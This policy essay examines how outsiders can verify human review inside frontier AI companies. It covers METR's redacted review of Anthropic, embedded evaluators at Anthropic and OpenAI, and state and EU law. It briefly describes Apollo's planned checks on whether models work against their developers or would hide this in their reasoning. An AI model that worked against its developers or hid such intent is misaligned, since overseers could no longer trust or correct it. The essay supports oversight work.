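Anthropic withheld some evidence from METR and much more from the public. METR described its flow of information as relatively narrow, and Anthropic refused a few of its requests for data. METR then submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. But according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's own team disagreed about some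 of it. Without that evidence, outsiders can't tell who was right.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that a full account of what drives the speedup would help other companies go faster too, which would make the danger worse. This is a serious reason to redact research methods, but it would be a much weaker reason to hide how many people reviewed a result.

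On the same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), about the August risk report. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that, from her reading of the findings and Anthropic's safety framework, the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed already. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes her comment in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

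People at an AI company have to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a mistake can delay safeguards. In May METR could object to how Anthropic had reached its answer. With internal data, it could also question whether the answer was right. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood against its framework.

### How deep an audit has to go

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) proposes four assurance levels for audits of AI companies. At each higher level, auditors get more access and have to trust the company less. Level 1 is a time-limited audit of a particular system, much like the outside tests that companies already commission. Level 4 is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors.

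The levels grade audits in general, so applying them to human evaluation takes some interpretation. An auditor at level 1 could rerun the deception test to see whether she gets the same rate, but she would not learn whether anyone at the company had read a transcript. At level 2 she might see internal documents and talk to staff. If she could also see the review logs, she could compare them with the sign-offs and ask the reviewers about any mismatch. Those steps would normally be enough to confirm a human check at a company that was careless but honest. At level 3 she could draw her own samples from the original records over a longer period, which would make selective disclosure harder.

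None of this would reliably expose a company that invented its logs and coached its staff. To catch such a company, an auditor would need the level 4 safeguards, such as receiving a fingerprint of the log every evening and planting test items without warning. METR had interviews and internal data at Anthropic, but Anthropic still decided which of METR's requests to grant.

An auditor can also have deep access but work under unacceptable terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organizations that evaluate AI, has published a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for the access, independence and transparency of outside evaluations. Readers who know that an evaluation met this standard have less reason to suspect that the company shaped the result. But evaluators could meet all of its conditions while testing only the model, without asking who reviewed the company's own tests.

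Internal auditors are better placed than outside reviewers to ask for a company's documents. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024), Jonas Schuett proposes that AI companies set up internal audit departments, as banks and other large firms do. Their staff would be independent of senior management, check whether the company's risk controls work, and report directly to the board of directors. At OpenAI, Helen Toner reportedly discovered missing approvals for GPT-4 features because she happened to ask for the documents. An internal auditor would request such documents routinely, and would not have to negotiate for access or redact anything before showing it to the board.

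But internal auditors work for the company, and outsiders may never see their findings. An AI company could have its internal auditors check all of its required human reviews and let an outside auditor repeat some of those checks. Suppose the internal auditors examine 200 reviews and wrongly clear 20 of them. An outside auditor who repeats 22 of the checks, chosen at random, has about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the mistakes. She could publish a judgement on the whole system after a few weeks' work.

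### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, both companies signed a White House accord that also called for outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI also published *Priorities and Principles for Effective Third Party Assessments* that month, but the details depended on the contracts. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets.

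On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. McCandlish has said that this arrangement is separate from the work that led to the November report. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the two arrangements whose published terms are clearest, METR's at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI. The details for METR come from Reuters and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, and those for Apollo come from Mother Jones, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

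| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as open as they are to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour |
| Talks with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to treat METR like a colleague working on alignment risks | Staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance; Apollo can ask for others |
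| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | What OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can redact narrow categories agreed beforehand | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

METR's terms at Anthropic would allow a real test of human review if the company keeps usable review logs. The team can publish findings about the company's practices as well as its models, but it is too small to read most of the transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring system flags. Six people reading full-time, at 100 transcripts each per day, would cover 3,000 in a working week, or 3% of the roughly 100,000 flagged. They would do better to check whether Anthropic's staff had done their own review.

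METR is also the only evaluator with this much access to Anthropic. The company is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. Those in the highest tier also get access close to an employee's. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

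At OpenAI, Apollo is to assess four claims about the company's models: that training did not encourage them to work against their developers, that rigorous tests do not bring out such behaviour, that the models have not tried it inside the company, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. To assess the third claim, Apollo will look at flagged behaviour, and it may notice whether anyone had followed up on the flags. But its announced tasks do not include checking whether people carried out the reviews that OpenAI's rules require.

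The other agreements are narrower or less clear. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI conceded in a footnote that this is less than METR had proposed. Transluce will look for weaknesses in the alignment tests OpenAI runs after training. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to a consultant's than an auditor's.

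Several observers think that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms give them less access than an employee has. Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI, reached a similar conclusion. OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It may do so, but the published terms support the critics, because an employee who could speak only to approved colleagues would have trouble finding out how a company works.

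A company that approves interviewees in advance can keep an auditor from meeting the people who skip their reviews. Suppose that 20 of a company's 100 reviewers sign without reading. An auditor who picks ten reviewers at random has about a 90% chance of meeting at least one of the 20. If the company picks ten from the careful 80, she will meet none of them. An unapproved employee could approach Apollo instead, but Apollo would have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That would probably deter someone who wants to admit that her team skips its reviews.

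Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and careless remarks. But if a reviewer tells Apollo that she approved a test without reading the transcripts, OpenAI has a reason not to confirm it. Apollo would then need a log showing what she had opened. Without one, Apollo could only report that OpenAI had declined to confirm a statement, and explain how this limited its conclusions.

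### Who pays, who chooses and who edits

Under Anthropic's own standard, evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it for money or operations. METR meets the financial part better than most auditors could because it is funded by donations, and it reported commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. The operational part is harder to meet because METR uses the model access and tokens it gets from AI companies for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A company that cut off this access could disrupt much of METR's work. METR could reduce this dependence by paying for the models it uses in its own research.

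Few auditors can fund their work through donations alone, and those that need the next contract have a reason to soften their findings. One remedy is for AI companies to pay into a common fund that an independent body distributes, so that no auditor's income depends on the company it examines. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Cooling-off periods usually require people to wait before they move between an auditor and the company it audits.

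Anthropic and OpenAI both choose who reviews them, which remains a problem even when the reviewers refuse payment. In many cases, OpenAI also approves the individual members of a team. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the one at large banks, where regulators station their own examiners, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiners and can't send them away. An AI company could come closer to this by letting an independent body assign its evaluators for a fixed term. The company could keep the right to object to an individual for a stated reason, such as a job offer from a competitor.

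Companies have reasons to worry about leaks. Anthropic withholds its model architecture from evaluators because they may also work for competitors. METR's embedded team works under binding agreements and can't share what it learns even with METR colleagues who are working with Anthropic on other projects. METR has also reported two security incidents this year, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive.

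An auditor checking that people did the required reviews needs to see few trade secrets. A competitor would learn almost nothing about building a better model from a log of who opened which transcripts, a staffing plan or a list of signatures. Some of these records contain personal data, but an auditor can read them on the company's premises and publish only totals. A company that shares benchmark scores for unreleased models can't convincingly cite trade secrets as its reason for withholding review logs.

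METR now has more freedom to publish its findings about Anthropic. Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of the 8 May review. It didn't use that right or redact anything, but readers can't know whether the possibility of a veto made METR more cautious. Since October, Anthropic has had no veto over what METR's embedded team publishes. The day before Anthropic announced this, METR had proposed that all developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews would help most with verifying human checks, because staff reviewers can say things in private that no log records.

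When a company and an evaluator disagree about redactions, a third party could read the full text. The British MP Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the unredacted November report. Anthropic declined on 4 December, saying that publication could speed up other developers. Byrne replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). He accepted that there was a case against publishing the material, but argued that Anthropic could still disclose it confidentially to a parliamentary committee, and asked for a copy on those terms by 11 December.

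## What Illinois, California, New York and the EU require

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own outside evaluators, negotiated the terms and kept some control over what the public could read. A law can take those choices away. By December 2026, Illinois, California and New York had each passed a law on the most advanced AI models, and the European Commission had gained the power to enforce the EU's rules for such models.

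Illinois, California and New York require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Neither these state laws nor the EU's requires a developer to have a person read a transcript or check an analysis. In the three states, human evaluation therefore becomes a legal duty mainly when a company writes it into its own framework.

Suppose a company promises in its framework that experts will read a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from the deception test before each release. The launch date is close, so the company has an AI model read the sample instead. It then states in the system card that experts read it. The company has broken a promise and made a false statement, and the laws treat the two differently.

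### Illinois and its annual audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Senate Bill 315) passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The governor signed it in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to mandate independent audits of leading AI developers.

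Most of the duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, such a company must publish and comply with a framework covering ten subjects. These include how it sets danger thresholds, how it reviews its risk assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house, and how it uses outside assessors. The company must describe its approach to each subject but can decide how much of the work people do.

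Also from 2028, the company must hire an independent auditor every year. The audit covers the whole section of the act that contains the framework duty, so the auditor must check whether the company did what its framework promises. In the example, she would ask for evidence that experts read the 1,000 transcripts. The act entitles her to all the materials she reasonably needs, but it does not require the company to log who opened which transcript. Without a log, she may have only a signature and the signer's word. She could still criticize the lack of records, because her report must assess the company's internal controls in detail.

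Her report must state whether the company "substantially complied" and describe any "material deviations". The act defines neither term. A company might argue that one skipped sample in a year of ten releases was immaterial, but that would be hard to defend if the sample was the main human check on a dangerous model.

The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The company can require her to work on its premises and can restrict her note-taking and copying. A strict ban on notes would make it hard for her to compare 1,000 signatures with an access log.

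Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If either asks to see the report itself, the company may still redact it, for example to protect trade secrets. But the report has to describe the audit's method and the kind of information the auditor reviewed. If the company doesn't redact that description, outsiders can see whether the auditor examined review records or only written policies.

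Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which can be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Failing to follow the framework and making a false statement about it are both violations, so the company in the example could be liable for each.

The two duties may start at different times. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the framework and audit obligations begin in 2028, a year after the act takes effect. The act sets no later date for the ban on false statements, so the ban appears to apply from January 2027. If so, a company could be liable for lying about a human check a year before Illinois requires the check.

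### California, where an insider has to speak up

Illinois borrowed much of its law from California and New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) created the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has applied since January 2026. Like the Illinois law, it requires companies to follow their published frameworks and bans false statements, with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. The company in the example would therefore already be breaking California law, but the attorney general might never find out because California does not require an audit.

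The ban exempts a company's good-faith statements if they are reasonable in the circumstances. A California State Assembly analysis lists this exemption among lawmakers' changes to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million. Suppose the employee who wrote the system card had seen 1,000 signed reviews and did not know that the reviewers had pasted in an AI's verdicts. The statement was probably made in good faith, but whether it was reasonable might depend on whether anyone had compared the signatures with the access log.

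The exemption covers only statements, so the company could still be liable for failing to follow its framework. It might argue, however, that it had assigned experts as promised and that they had deceived it.

Vague wording is harder to judge. If the company wrote only "we reviewed 1,000 transcripts" in its system card, it could reply that an AI's reading counts as a review. The ban also covers misleading statements, and a reader who knows the framework would assume that experts had read the transcripts. But a statement has to be *materially* misleading to break the ban, and the company might argue that its AI reads transcripts as well as people do. To support this, it would need to compare its AI with human reviewers, and companies rarely publish such comparisons.

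California also covers models that a company uses before releasing them. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are exempt from public records requests. The ban on false statements also covers private ones, so falsely claiming expert review in a summary would break the law, but a company could avoid making such a claim by not saying who did the review.

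Without an audit, the state depends heavily on insiders. The act protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. If a manager tells such an employee to sign for transcripts that an AI read, she can report this to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over her or the power to investigate. She needs reasonable cause to believe that the company violated the act, and breaking its own framework is a violation. If the framework had not promised human reading, and the company had not lied about it, she would need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. That standard is much harder to meet if she knows only that nobody read a sample.

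If the company punishes her and she sues, she must first show that her report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must share the reports with directors every quarter, but not with any officer or director accused in a report.

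Lawmakers removed contractors from the protection, according to a California Legislature analysis, so a company could have its transcripts read by people whom this part of the act does not cover. The protection also does not cover employees who go to a reporter, which is how several of the known lapses became public. From 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymized totals of employees' reports each year, which may give outsiders a first indication of how often staff complain.

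California added two laws about auditors in September 2026. The first, SB 813, requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one, but a developer might want to because an audit to a recognized standard counts as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit over harm caused by AI.

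The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may conduct certain AI audits, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They can't negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, and the public can report their misconduct. These rules may produce better auditors, but neither law requires an audit of the company in the example.

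### New York from January 2027

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

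The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the same two rules as California's law, so from January the company in the example would break both in New York too. The act requires no audit and has no section on whistleblowers, although the state's general labour law may protect an employee who reports a violation.

New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, while California and Illinois require only a description of its approach. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the state's act, which also has a section on rulemaking. If the office's powers extend that far, it could require companies to state which checks people carry out.

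In all three states, a company can also change the promise, but it has to publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. A company could replace "experts will read" with "an AI model will read" on 1 March, have the AI read the transcripts on 2 March and publish the new framework on 30 March. It would arguably have followed its framework throughout, but for four weeks anyone reading its website would have believed that experts were reading the transcripts. A rule that a weaker promise takes effect only on publication would close this gap.

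### The EU's rules for models, and why Article 14 does not help

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, titled "Human oversight", applies to high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them while they are in use, for example so that a recruiter can overrule a bad ranking. The article mentions automation bias, but it does not cover who reads the transcripts when a developer tests a general-purpose model before release. The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

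Article 55 of the act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, document adversarial testing, and assess and reduce systemic risks. The article does not specify whether a person or an AI has to judge the results. These rules took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to request information, demand access to models or order recalls began a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

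Companies can show that they comply with EU rules by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The European Commission describes the code's safety and security chapter, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign the code.

Signatories to the EU's code of practice must have independent external evaluators test their models. The encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists two exemptions, one for companies that can show their model is about as safe as one that already complies and one for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator. The evaluators might find that a model deceives people more often than the company claimed, but they have no duty to check who read the company's transcripts.

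The code's rules on records are more useful here. A signatory sends the EU's AI Office a report on each model, describing how the company ran and scored its evaluations. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The signatory must also keep records of the key decisions in its risk assessment. An official could read five samples from an evaluation in an hour and form her own view of the model's behaviour. To find out whether the company's experts had read the rest, she would have to ask for the access logs, which the code does not clearly require the company to keep.

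In the example, replacing the experts with an AI would not in itself violate Article 55. A signatory would have broken the code's requirement to carry out its own framework, but the code is voluntary. To fine the company for the replacement, the Commission would have to show that the evaluation fell short of the act's requirements. Giving the Commission a false answer is riskier for the company, because the act allows fines for incorrect or misleading information. These fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

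The AI Act extends EU whistleblower law to breaches of the Act. That law is also broader than California's protection, because it covers contractors and, under some conditions, people who go to the press.

### The White House accord beside the laws

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The Associated Press headlined its report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

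An auditor hired under the accord might still discover that an AI had read the transcripts. The accord can also have an indirect legal effect, because a company that falsely claimed an outside auditor had checked its human reviews could break California's ban on false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

| Rules | Does having an AI read the sample break them? | Does the false statement break them? | Who might find out? | Maximum penalty |
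|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Yes, once the framework duty begins in 2028 | Yes, apparently from January 2027 | Annual auditor, whistleblowers | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| California | Yes | Yes, unless made reasonably and in good faith | Whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
| New York | Yes, from January 2027 | Yes, from January 2027, with the same exemption | Whistleblowers, under general law | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
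| EU | Not by itself | Yes, if the company gives it to the Commission | AI Office, whistleblowers | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| White House accord | Perhaps, depending on the company's controls | No legal breach of the accord | Auditor hired by the company | None |

Illinois has the same good-faith exemption as the other two states. In all three, the law requires a company to keep the promise only if it is in the company's framework. Falsely claiming to have kept a promise made elsewhere, such as in a blog post, could still count as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

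As of December 2026, only California and the EU could have punished the company in the example, and neither appears to have publicly penalized a developer for skipping a human check. The lack of penalties is weak evidence that developers are complying, because the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months and nobody in California is required to look for violations. Federal law can also override California's act, so Congress could remove the duty before a court tests it.

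### Whether the penalties are large enough

Reading 1,000 transcripts at ten minutes each takes about 167 hours, which costs $25,000 at $150 an hour. If a company that skipped the reading had a 10% chance of getting caught and paying the full $1 million, the expected penalty would be $100,000. Skipping would therefore lose money on average if the company saved only the wages.

But five reviewers need about four working days to read the sample. If the launch has to wait for them, and the new model would bring in $5 million a day, the delay costs $20 million. The company would save money by skipping the review even if it were certain to pay the maximum penalties for both the broken promise and the false statement. If the company's annual revenue were $50 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, so even a 2% chance of paying it would outweigh the cost of the delay.

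This calculation leaves out damage to a company's reputation. It also assumes one violation of each kind, and the state laws do not specify how to count them. If every release with an unread sample counted as a separate violation, five releases could cost a company $13 million in Illinois for the broken promises alone.

The three state laws leave penalties to the attorney general and don't let customers sue for violations, but investors may have a stronger legal remedy. Under US securities law, people who buy shares can sue a company over a materially false statement in its registration filing. If a company going public falsely wrote there that experts read a sample before every release, it could owe far more than $1 million. The investors would have to show that the claim was important to someone deciding whether to buy.

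### The case against requiring human steps

Business groups object that governments are regulating a kind of audit that barely exists. Citizen Portal reports that Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told lawmakers AB 1405 was "premature" because AI auditing has no objective standards for judging an auditor's quality. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, compared AI audits to the audited financial statements that businesses already rely on.

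Bennett's point about standards is fair, because an auditor in Illinois will have to apply "generally accepted auditing standards" to questions they were not written for. The point is less persuasive for the simplest question, whether a named person opened the transcripts she signed for, because answering it requires little more than comparing two records.

Outside checks can also be expensive. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. An auditor who had to pay for access might examine less. But checking whether people read a sample of 1,000 transcripts costs far less than investigating a break-in, and the main duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million.

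A stronger objection is that a law requiring people to read transcripts could remain in force long after AI became better at reading them. Scarce experts would then spend time on work that adds little. A legislature could avoid this by letting a company replace the human readers with AI once an outside auditor confirms that the AI does at least as well on cases with known answers.

The state laws avoid rigid requirements by letting each company decide what to promise, but this rewards vagueness. A company that promises to have experts read 1,000 transcripts can break the law if they read only 900, while one that promises to "review results as appropriate" can probably comply without reading any. Lawyers will advise companies to choose the second wording. A modest fix would require every framework to state which steps people carry out, how many items they examine and who is responsible for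 the result. A company could still state that people examine no items, but the public would then know this.

People can also come to treat mandatory steps as a formality, as some operators did with the rounds at Seabrook. A fine for missing signatures may lead reviewers to sign more without reading more. Regulators could therefore require fewer steps and ask for both the number of reviews and the share of planted test items that reviewers catch.

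Liability may discourage companies from keeping good records, since a log showing that reviewers spent seven seconds on each transcript is evidence against the company. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission dealt with a similar problem by waiving fines for plant owners that found and corrected their own false logs. The state laws tie penalties to the severity of a violation, so an attorney general could do the same, but none promises leniency to a company that reports its own skipped reviews.
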